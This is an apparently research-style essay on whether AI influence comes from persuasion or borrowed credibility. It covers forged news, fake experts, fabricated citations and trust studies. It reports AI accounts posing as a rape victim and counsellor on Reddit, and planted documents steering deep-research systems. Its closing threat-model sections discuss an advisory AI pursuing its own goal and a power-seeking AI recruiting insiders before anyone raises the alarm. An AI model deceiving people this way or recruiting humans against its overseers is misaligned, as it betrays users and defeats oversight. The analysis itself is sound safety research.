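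Some of the forgeries were meant to make people comply more than to convince them. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, the campaign posted fake warnings from intelligence agencies about terror attacks at polling stations. Such a warning might keep people at home even if they only half believe it, because staying home is easy and an attack would be terrible. ISD gives no evidence that the warnings kept anyone at home.

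X had not removed most of the items by the time ISD looked, but only one of the 135 drew much attention from real users. It was a video falsely claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, and it reached 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it and other prominent accounts passed it on. Most likes and shares on the campaign's posts came from a network of bots, all within a single minute.

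### Invented experts

An invented expert has to fool a journalist before reaching the public. Waugh (2025), in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts*, found that fake profiles were used to answer journalists' online requests for comment, possibly with AI-written answers. After this investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, publishers including News UK and Reach deleted or amended dozens of stories. Press Gazette later named 50 suspect experts who, according to Lee (2026) in *Inside the media's fake expert problem*, had appeared more than 1,000 times in the British media.

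The motive is usually commercial. Press Gazette's *Named 50 experts and linked brands publishers should treat with caution* explains that search engines rank a company's website higher if newspapers link to it. A company therefore gains from supplying an "expert" whose quotation comes with a link.

In *Faces of fakery*, a later investigation, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked the experts quoted in 250 articles from five British newspapers. They found 24 who did not exist, could not be traced online or were not named in the article. That is about one for every ten articles, but the rate for British newspapers in general is probably lower, because Waugh and Ponsford chose newspapers that had published fakes before. Some of the untraceable experts may be real.

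Readers of such an article see only the quotation, not the fake profile, and may reasonably assume that a reporter spoke to the person quoted. The supplier deceives the journalist, and the newspaper then publishes the quotation in good faith, which lends it the newspaper's credibility.

Whole articles can get into trusted outlets the same way. *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by an AI-generated "freelancer" in August 2025, according to the OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025). Sometimes the outlet itself is doubtful. Techdirt describes a site called News-USA Today, easily confused with the newspaper *USA Today*, that quoted five nonexistent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) within two months in 2026.

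### The Reddit experiment

The best-known test of AI under false identities is the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people award a delta symbol to comments that change their view. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' own summary, their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI.

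| Who commented | What distinguished the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | Used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | Used only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community style | Came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
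| Human users | Ordinary comments replying directly to a post | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personal information made almost no difference, as in the *Science* experiments. The figures cover only 478 posts because the researchers left out those later deleted. But even if no deleted post had led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 6% or 7%, still twice the human rate.

Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, the accounts posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as Linch notes. A researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content but let these identities through, and the forum's users never suspected the accounts of using AI.

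The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but its subjects did not know about it and so could not consent. They had come to the forum to argue with other people. Using an account to pose as a rape victim also exploits the trust that real victims depend on when they speak. The researchers planned to tell the forum only after the experiment ended, and scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch calls it unethical too, but considers it more realistic for that reason, since anyone using AI to manipulate people would also lie.

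The experiment cannot show how much the lies helped, because the researchers randomized what the AI knew about the poster and how it wrote, but not whether it claimed a false identity. The summary doesn't mention the invented identities or compare comments with and without them. A trauma counsellor's opinion about abuse should carry more weight than a stranger's, so the identities may have added a lot. But the AI had other advantages over the average user. For each post, it wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

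The Reddit accounts' replies in the two most successful versions also came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. This weakens Linch's comparison with OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, in which the model did much worse.

To isolate the effect of the identities, researchers would have to forbid them in a random half of the comments. If this reduced the success rate from 17% to 10%, they would need about 370 posts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could do this ethically with volunteers who know that some of the people they meet may be AIs with invented backgrounds, but that warning would make them more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users.

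### AI text in newspapers

Much more AI-written text reaches the public through real newspapers, usually without a label. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

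False alarms can explain very little of this. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly any writers had access to ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the summer sample, but it flagged 17,059. However, Pangram doesn't show what the AI did in a mixed article, and the AI may only have tidied a reporter's sentences.

AI use was most common in smaller newspapers, which have the least money for checking. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. By subject, it flagged 28% of weather reports, where using AI to turn a forecast into sentences can do little harm, but also 12% of health articles.

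In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, AI text was concentrated in the opinion pages. Pangram flagged 4.6% of their opinion articles that summer and 0.7% of their news articles. Staff columnists hardly used AI, while guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists used it most. The AI text in these guest articles gains credibility from both the newspaper and the famous author. Most of the flagged articles mixed AI and human writing, so the opinions may well have been the author's own.

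Readers had little chance of knowing when an article used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed it. Sometimes the reporter may not have known either. In one local paper, a human-written story about a grant for planting greenery at schools included a quotation that Pangram flagged as AI-generated, probably from a statement someone had sent in.

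The AI-written articles also contained more errors. Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. The AI may not account for all of the difference, because newspapers that rely on it may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Whatever the cause, a reader who trusts every article in the paper equally will trust the AI-written ones too much.

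### Fabricated references in official reports

Governments and consultancies have published AI fabrications under their own names. In December 2024, the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Deloitte's report appeared on a government website the following July. It cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quote from a court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reports.

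Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that Deloitte used generative AI to complete the report's citations and summarize a legal case, and broke its own policy by not telling the department. The department accepted the report, then learned of the errors from a journalist whom a welfare academic had alerted. One legal scholar confirmed that two books the report attributed to her did not exist.

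Deloitte corrected the references, and the department demanded back the final payment of about A$98,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, which may be true, since it had examined the computer system itself. But if the findings did not depend on the references, the references only appeared to support them, serving as authority cues for readers who would never look them up.

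South Africa's draft national AI policy passed review at a higher level. The Cabinet approved it in March 2026, according to IT-Online, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). Journal editors had told News24 that they never published the articles in question, The Next Web reports. Malatsi thought the most likely explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

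At least six of the 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. A reviewer who checked ten at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding a fake.

Nobody in these cases seems to have wanted to deceive the public about the evidence. Someone saved time on references, a reviewer trusted that the author had read them, and the public trusted that the institution had checked them.

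An official document can also change what people do without convincing them. In June 2026, the US health department issued grant notices that required teenage pregnancy prevention programmes to teach "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how the body works. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia remarked that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, which it called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to the plaintiffs' evidence, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited.

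Organizations that wanted the money would have had to follow the notices whatever they thought of the studies. In August the court temporarily blocked the new policy, mainly because the department had not explained it and Congress had funded the programme for a wider range of approaches. The references were a small part of the case, but they show that text with fabricated support can become a binding funding rule, and that it may take a lawsuit for anyone to examine it.

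All of these cases came to light because a named source turned out not to exist, which any determined reader can discover. The same is true of the report that the consultancy KPMG withdrew in June 2026. In *KPMG pulled its AI report*, Constantin (2026) writes that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others had denied the report's claims about their use of AI. An AI summary that cites real studies but leaves out the inconvenient ones would cause no such scandal. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how much AI text has entered official documents, or how slanted it is.

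Academic peer review can miss many citations to papers that don't exist. ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, rejected many submissions because reviewers noticed nonexistent references. It then ran an automated check on the papers it had accepted, had people verify the results, and found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent literature.

### How many people forgeries reach

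A common objection to worries about impersonation is that most forgeries reach almost nobody unless someone with a following repeats them. Operation Overload fits this well, as does Newstop Africa, a fake news brand with an AI newsreader, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Newstop Africa's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers several such campaigns, AI has made covert propaganda faster to produce and more plentiful, but not much better.

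Greater volume could still help a campaign that depends on luck. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts nearly 600 forged items since September 2024, along with more than 700 emails targeting media organizations and fact-checkers. If one forgery in 135 succeeds, 600 should produce four or five successes. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because ISD's sample contained only one success. Even a low rate may be worthwhile, because AI reduces the cost of each attempt.

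Other cases do not fit the objection. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic hosts and automated narration. The channels imitated news reports and sometimes included events that never happened. The nearly two billion views could come from 20 million people watching 100 videos each, which would still be a large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) reports that similar channels aimed at Canadians, with stories about election fraud and Alberta separatism, passed five million views before YouTube removed most of them.

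These channels copied the look of television news and did not need a celebrity to share their videos, because YouTube's recommendations could bring them viewers. A forgery does need some means of distribution, as the objection says, but this does not have to be a trusted person. Distribution also seems to have mattered more than borrowed credibility, since a forged Deutsche Welle report without an audience did far worse than a channel with no reputation that YouTube's algorithm happened to recommend.

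The objection does not apply to text that passes through an institution, because the text reaches the institution's existing audience. An AI-written article in a local paper reaches the paper's usual readers on the day it appears.

### Whether beliefs changed

Except for the Reddit experiment, none of the impersonation or publishing cases includes a measure of whether people's beliefs changed. A view count shows only that a video played, not whether the viewer thought it was genuine or was already convinced. In the Reddit experiment, a delta is a person's own statement that their view has changed, but the effect of the arguments cannot be separated from the effect of the false identities.

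Researchers could measure what a forged logo adds by showing people the same video with and without it. The logo might add little, as the health agencies' names did in Favero and colleagues' experiment, or it might matter more because a forger usually makes a new claim.

When text passes through an institution, AI's influence depends on how the text differs from what the institution would have published without AI. Russell and colleagues note that a single opinion article can shift readers' views, but if a senator would have made the same case without AI, then AI accounts for little of that shift. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that better writing would add a point or so. AI has a larger effect on beliefs only if it changes the content, by inventing a statistic or by favouring one side across thousands of articles by different authors. Invented claims are common enough in the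 newspaper sample to make this a real possibility, but nobody has tested how many readers believed them.

Careless use of AI may instead reduce people's trust in an institution. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that irresponsible use of AI by governments, politicians and the media could harm democracy more than AI systems built to sway elections. Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, presents this as an opinion and cites surveys in which people expect AI to make these institutions worse. It is unknown whether Australians trusted their welfare department less after the Deloitte affair. An invented footnote gives an institution's opponents much less to use against it than the CIA's sham vaccination campaign did in Pakistan.

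## AI assistants as trusted sources, and the sources they trust

People may also come to trust an AI assistant itself, without the backing of a newspaper or government. Someone who asks an assistant about recipes, spreadsheets and tax forms every week can often see whether its answers work. If they usually do, that person may also believe the assistant on subjects they cannot check, such as a war or a vaccine. But the assistant's answers depend on its training data and the web pages it finds, so its users also depend on which sources it favours.

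### Use and trust

Far more Americans use chatbots to look things up than to follow the news. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, a quarter or fewer for medical advice, and 13% for news. In August 2025, Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 2% got news this way often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The two surveys asked about news differently, so they do not show whether getting news from chatbots is becoming more common.

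Few Americans say they would turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a Pew poll in which 36% said they would start with their preferred news organization, down from 54% in 2018, while 28% would start with a search engine, 19% with social media and 1% with a chatbot. People have mostly moved from their preferred news organizations to search engines and social media. But search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their links, and people who read one may not think of it as using a chatbot.

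How often people use AI doesn't reliably show how much they trust it, since someone can ask a chatbot about chest pain and still call a doctor, or trust it completely but rarely need it. Researchers in Germany asked about trust directly in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* (Beckmann, Link and Bachl, 2025). Participants rated their trust in AI at 2.3 out of 5, well below their trust in science (4.2) and in STIKO, the expert committee that recommends vaccines in Germany (3.6). About half of them had never used a tool like ChatGPT, so these ratings may be a poor guide to trust among people who now use one every day.

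### The same advice from a chatbot and an expert

Beckmann and colleagues also ran something close to the missing experiment, in which the same words appear under the name of either an AI or a trusted institution. They showed 1,029 people one argument for flu vaccination, taken from German health authorities, and randomly attributed it to ChatGPT, STIKO, STIKO working with ChatGPT, or nobody.

On a five-point scale, people rated the argument 0.40 points stronger when it was labelled as coming from STIKO than when it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT. They rated the unlabelled version 0.22 points above the ChatGPT version and not significantly below the STIKO version, so about half of the gap came from the ChatGPT label making the argument look weaker. They rated the jointly labelled version 0.25 points below the STIKO version, which suggests that an institution can lose much of its advantage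 by disclosing that it used AI.

This only partly supports the credibility position. People rated the argument's strength and accuracy, but the researchers did not measure whether it changed their minds about vaccination. The analysis also left out 130 people who could not correctly recall the source, so the results apply only to readers who notice labels. Among the rest, the gap between STIKO and ChatGPT was larger for people who trusted STIKO more, but no smaller for people who trusted AI more.

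A US study of health advice found a similar ranking. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 adults to judge advice about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. The advice supposedly came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The first two columns below cover the cholesterol and chest pain advice.

| Supposed source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
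|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The nurse scored highest on every measure, but people rated both AI sources as fairly competent. Calling the AI a medical specialist did not raise its ratings.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as the source did. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 for credibility, against 3.12 for advice that was accurate but surprising. Landrum and colleagues conclude that content may influence trust more than the source does. This does not quite show that better arguments earn more trust, because both versions were accurate and people gave more credit to what they already expected to hear.

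The study also suggests that AI could appeal to people who distrust doctors. The more sceptical people were of medicine, the more competent they found the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18). But the result was exploratory and did not hold for ChatGPT. The study's model implies that the AI nurse would match the human nurse only among the very few people who are about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average.

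Outside medicine, the gap between AI and human sources may be smaller. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people mostly judged news articles and social media posts equally credible whether they were labeled as AI or human, though they rated posts attributed to humans slightly higher.

### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is one reason to expect people to trust AI. People may expect a machine to be more objective and accurate than a person because it has no career to protect, no party to support and no bad moods. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar introduced the idea well before ChatGPT existed.

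In a German experiment, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues expected people to see a chatbot as more objective than a human scientist and therefore trust it more, but found the reverse. The 1,059 participants read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy, with average trust ratings of 5.6 out of 7 for the scientist and 5.1 for the chatbot. Participants did link objectivity to trust. Landrum and colleagues likewise found that people saw no less political bias in AI sources than in a nurse, though most saw none in any of them.

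A scientist and a nurse are hard to beat. The machine heuristic may have more influence when the alternative is a source that people associate with a political side, as in Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*. In this experiment, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. The researchers divided them into four groups:

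- a control group that saw no credibility label
- a group that saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning
- a group that saw the same labels reversed
- a group that saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility.

Each headline also appeared with a random number of likes, shares and comments, which had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought it was. All the labels, including the reversed ones, raised accuracy ratings, so people may have taken any label as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

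Genuine Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did, while ChatGPT's assessments did more to make people willing to share a headline. ChatGPT therefore did not clearly outrank the institutional label, despite the paper's title. But its assessments had a more consistent effect, which was about the same across political groups. Ground News labels had less influence on conservatives than on liberals and moderates, and less when a headline clashed with the reader's politics. The machine heuristic predicts this difference, though partisan attacks on an AI can make it seem less neutral.

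People also gave much higher ratings to headlines that ChatGPT called accurate than to those it called inaccurate. Hoq and colleagues treat this as evidence of ChatGPT's influence, but they do not report assigning its verdicts at random. The headlines it called accurate may have been more believable to begin with. Showing the same headline with opposite verdicts would separate the two explanations.

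The comparison with institutions was also uneven. A Ground News label describes political leaning, while ChatGPT's assessment directly answered the question participants were asked. Ground News also lacks the standing of a health agency or a court. The experiment therefore shows that an AI's verdict can compete with a media-bias label, but not that people trust AI more than institutions.

### Deference without a sales pitch

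Most of these experiments measured people's reactions to a single encounter. Daily use could create a different kind of trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that people come to defer to a source that keeps proving useful. Believing the AI would usually be in the user's own interest, so the AI would not need to be skilled at persuasion. People who check everything would also work more slowly than people who don't, which gives them a reason to stop checking.

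Probability theory supports part of this argument. Suppose a user starts with no idea how reliable an assistant is and considers every level of reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the first *n* answers all turn out to be right, the chance that the next one is right becomes

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 50 correct answers, the estimated chance that the next one is correct is 51/52, or about 98%. If the assistant is equally reliable whether a claim is true or false, its assertion that a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 51. That is enough to raise someone's confidence in the claim from 20% to 93%, even if the assistant gives no reasons.

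The formula assumes that the next question is like the previous 50. A user can test a spreadsheet calculation in a minute but may never find out whether a summary of a trade dispute was fair. Most of an assistant's track record comes from questions with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about the rest. An assistant could be excellent at spreadsheets and slanted on trade, and its user would see only the successes.

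The effect of helpful early advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* somewhat supports the idea that a good record makes AI more persuasive. Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot had a weak effect, but this is little evidence against the idea because users had not asked for the chatbot's opinion.

One objection is that people who defer to an AI assistant are relying on its competence, not being persuaded by it. This is right about the cause: they defer for the same reason a pilot follows the instruments, which is that they trust them to be accurate. If an assistant deserves the same confidence, deferring to it is sensible, and if it later misleads people, the fault lies in its reliability or honesty.

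Researchers therefore need to know how often an assistant is wrong about things its users cannot check, and how often those users notice the errors. But the objection does not reduce the effect on beliefs. Someone who adopts a false view because a usually reliable assistant stated it is just as mistaken as someone who was argued into it. Such deference would support the credibility position without requiring superpersuasion.

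### Which sources models favour

When an assistant finds pages that disagree, it has to follow one of them or report the conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the named source affects this choice in 13 freely available language models. They used made-up facts about made-up people, places and organizations, so the models could not rely on their training data. Each model received two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and had to pick an answer.

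The researchers first measured the probability that a model would pick answer A when neither table had a source. They then named a source for each table and measured it again:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources).

A positive result means that A's source added more support than its rival's source did. "Preference" here means this change in probability and does not imply that the model has opinions about newspapers.

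All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Without other evidence, this ranking is reasonable, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger to have the correct date of birth for someone.

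Showing a social media user's table twice was enough to make every model favour it over the government's table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Showing identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points, but putting both users' names above a single table produced a shift of only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. An exact copy from the same person has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' theorem it should not change which table a model favours.

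Asking a model which sources it finds credible does not reliably reveal its preferences. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it showed when choosing between facts. But the models were fairly small or old, and they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. A current assistant that can search and compare pages might do better.

Real subjects give a model more to set against a source. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims. They varied the source from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (level 1) to a large randomized trial (level 4). They then calculated

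trust elasticity = shift towards the challenge / (source level × evidence level),

where the shift is measured on a seven-point scale of agreement. When the challenge defended a clearly false claim, the models hardly moved. They moved more when the original claim was partly true but exaggerated, or reasonable but too absolute. With weak evidence, a more authoritative source was enough to produce a larger shift.

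The formula makes the models look somewhat more resistant than they were. A model that moved three points after being told about a large trial from the World Health Organization would score only 3/16, or about 0.19. The average scores on clearly false claims ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, so these averages could include substantial shifts. Still, the two models with the highest scores never reversed their position on these claims.

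### False documents in AI research reports

Assistants can now also spend many steps searching the web and writing a long report, which companies call deep research. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave such systems 100 research tasks and planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the material the systems could find. They tested two open-source systems, each with three different language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

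The open-source systems never reached the false conclusions without planted documents, but a single planted document led them to do so in 54.7% of reports. The table shows the results with three planted documents when the researchers changed the apparent source or the format.

| Planted documents | Open-source systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority source, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
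| Medium-authority source, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority source, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority source, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High-authority source, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High-authority source, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Format and source authority both worked as authority cues, but format mattered more in the open-source systems. Replacing a research paper with a social media post reduced adoption by 23.5 percentage points, while replacing a high-authority source with a low-authority one reduced it by 14.8 points. Authority mattered more in Gemini, where the change in format reduced adoption by 26 points and the change in authority reduced it by 46.

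The models behind the open-source systems could recognize the documents as false, but apparently failed to apply this ability during the experiment. Beforehand, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check each document separately, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of those five models later accepted the false conclusions while writing reports.

The timing of a false document affected whether the system adopted it, but its position in the search results made almost no difference. Adoption was 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the system wrote its report. Unlike early material, late material has little competition from the results of later searches.

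The researchers placed the documents where the systems would encounter them, whereas someone spreading a false claim would first have to get a page into the search results. These rates therefore don't estimate how often deep research goes wrong in practice. A language model supplied the institutions' names, so the study may understate the influence of a famous institution.

Propaganda can also enter a model earlier, through its training data. Research led by Hannah Waight found large amounts of Chinese state media text in open Chinese-language training data. Further training on such text made an open model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Commercial models also answered the same questions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, although other differences between Chinese and English texts could contribute to that gap. Users cannot easily check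 for this influence, because an answer can reflect state media without citing it.

### One claim from page to reader

Research has found no link between vaccination and autism. But the University of Erfurt's *New study* reports that the CDC, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began emphasizing that a link cannot be ruled out. The study found that this message made people less willing to vaccinate and more mistrustful.

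Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism, and the assistant finds the CDC's statement. That statement has to pass several checks before the parent believes it.

| Step | Check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes the claim | Review by its own scientists | Political leaders change the message |
| The assistant finds the page | Filters against dubious websites | The page is on a genuine government site |
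| The assistant compares the page with other evidence | Its training data and other pages | Other sites repeat the claim, or the page turns up just before the assistant writes its answer |
| The assistant writes its answer | A citation and a note that other evidence disagrees | The answer leaves out the disagreement |
| The parent reads the answer | Following the link, or asking someone else | The link confirms only that the agency made the claim |

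The genuine CDC page passes the second and last steps, but a forged one may not, because a filter or an attentive parent might notice the wrong web address.

Comparison with other evidence is probably the strongest check here. Models are trained on a lot of vaccine research, and Qi and Lerman found that models resist clearly false health claims. However, "cannot be ruled out" is harder to refute than "vaccines cause autism", because no study can exclude every possible link. If the assistant explains this and describes the research, it corrects a false official claim instead of spreading it, and the parent will be better informed than someone who read only the CDC's page.

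If that check fails, the parent may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the parent starts out 20% sure of a link and gives the CDC and the assistant a likelihood ratio of 4 each. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 16 and raises the parent's belief to 80%. But if the assistant merely repeated the CDC's page, the combined ratio should have stayed at 4 and the belief should have risen only to 50%.

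The answer may also reach parents who would have ignored the agency. If it leaves out the CDC's name, a parent who distrusts the government has no reason to discount the claim. Parents who already worry about vaccines may accept the claim especially easily. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, surprising advice lost more credibility when the stakes were high, so a worried parent might find correct reassurance harder to believe than a false warning.

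Asking a second assistant helps only if it does not rely on the same page as the first. A paediatrician who knows the original studies would be a more independent check.

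## What each answer implies for threat models

A threat model describes who could do harm, by what means and with what resources. If arguments are the main source of influence, the main threat is anyone with a very persuasive model. If credibility or reach matters more, the main threat is anyone who can forge or control a source that people already use, or become such a source.

### Four threat models

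| | Scarce resource | People affected | Visibility | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a highly persuasive model | Attention | Those who reply, often 1% to 2% of those contacted | High, because strangers receive the messages and can share them | Much of the effect fades within months, and opponents can respond |
| Impersonator | A way to get the forgery seen | Usually almost nobody, occasionally millions | High once the forgery spreads | The real organization can disown it |
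| Insider or owner who steers a trusted assistant or institution | Control over what it tells people | Potentially its whole audience | Low, because each user sees only their own answers | Undoing the change is quick, but finding everyone it misled is hard |
| AI that routinely advises decision-makers | A record of good advice | A few people directly, and everyone their decisions affect | Very low, because bad advice can look like an honest mistake | Depends on whether the decision can be undone |

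An owner can change an assistant's instructions more easily than an insider can, because the owner can order the change, while an employee acting secretly has to hide it from colleagues. An AI that advises a minister could mislead them without anyone intending harm, either because of a flaw in its training or because it pursues a goal of its own.

Correcting a false belief may not repair the damage. If a forged terror warning keeps someone away from a polling station, it is too late for them to vote when they learn the truth the next day.

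### A large effect on a few or a small effect on many

Suppose a country has 50 million adults. An outsider's chatbot texts all of them about a policy, 1.7% reply, as in one midterm campaign, and each conversation shifts the person by 10 attitude points. The total is

50 million × 0.017 × 10 = 8.5 million person-points.

Meanwhile, the owner of an assistant with 20 million users secretly instructs it to favour the same policy. If this shifts each user by 1 point, about the effect of Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot, the total is

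20 million × 1 = 20 million person-points.

The owner has more than twice the influence. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for the two to have equal influence.

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which they tie | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply to the outsider | 1.7% | 4% | About 1% to 2% in reported campaigns, though one vendor claims 5% to 10% |
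| Effect of a conversation | 10 points | 23.5 points | An estimated 15.9 points for the most persuasive settings in the *Science* experiments |
| Users of the assistant | 20 million | 8.5 million | Invented |
| Effect on each user | 1 point | 0.4 points | Roughly 0 to 2 points, from the confidence interval |

The result depends most on the effect on each user, because the evidence is compatible with no effect at all. An effect of one point may also be too high for ordinary use, because Velez and colleagues encouraged people to chat often and about economic topics. If economic topics came up a third as often in ordinary use, and the effect fell in proportion, the owner's total would be about 6.7 million, less than the outsider's.

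But some users would ask the assistant about the policy themselves. If 5% did, and each of those conversations had the full 10-point effect, the owner would gain another 10 million person-points. In those conversations, the owner would be as persuasive as the outsider and have less trouble getting people to listen.

A more persuasive chatbot would not change the result by itself. At 15.9 points per conversation, the outsider's total would be 13.5 million points, still well below 20 million. An outsider would do better to get more replies.

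### Who controls the supply of arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that the main danger of persuasive AI is that a few companies could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", meaning the arguments available to a society when it discusses an issue. McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because humans have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy.

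The argument has two steps. First, AI removes the limits that time and labour place on how many arguments a person can produce, so its owners can make up for weak arguments by producing more of them. Second, building a leading model takes so much money, skill and infrastructure that very few companies can do it. Those companies could then decide which arguments people hear, and could distort public debate even with good intentions.

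An assistant could skew people's beliefs through its choice of arguments even if every listener is rational. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a tax proposal, and an assistant usually presents eight in favour and two against. Someone who carefully weighs the ten they hear will still end up too favourable to the proposal, because they don't know what the assistant left out.

The second step is weaker than the first, because the *Science* experiments showed that a small, freely available model can be about as persuasive as a commercial one. Producing arguments also doesn't guarantee that people will read them, as the failed propaganda operations show.

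McKenna's conclusion is more convincing as a claim about distribution. Anyone can generate a thousand arguments about a tax, but few companies run an assistant that millions of people consult. Competition would limit their power if users noticed a slant and switched to another assistant. It would help less if the slant was too subtle to notice, or if rival assistants shared it.

### Winning over a few key people

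Person-points are a poor measure of a threat that depends on greatly changing the beliefs of a few people. Someone with the passwords to a data centre, or the authority to approve a weapon, may matter more than a million voters. An AI seeking power could look for a few such people to act for it, and would not need to be famous or trusted beforehand.

Persuasive skill might matter a great deal here, partly because strong arguments can help an unknown speaker win trust. Linch counts building relationships and reshaping people's preferences as forms of persuasion, and an experiment with a single short conversation hardly tests either. Linch also notes that when AI beat professional fundraisers, the donations were fractions of a pound, so the result may be a poor guide to larger decisions.

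The difficulty with recruiting people is that some of them will report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approaches people one at a time, that 2% agree to help and 10% raise the alarm, and that the first alarm ends the attempt. The chance that it recruits someone before anyone reports it is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17%.

Either doubling the share who agree or halving the share who report it raises this figure to 29%. People can recognize a threat more easily when a stranger asks for help with a plot than when a familiar assistant recommends one supplier over another. Trust may therefore help a persuader as much by preventing alarm as by making its arguments convincing.

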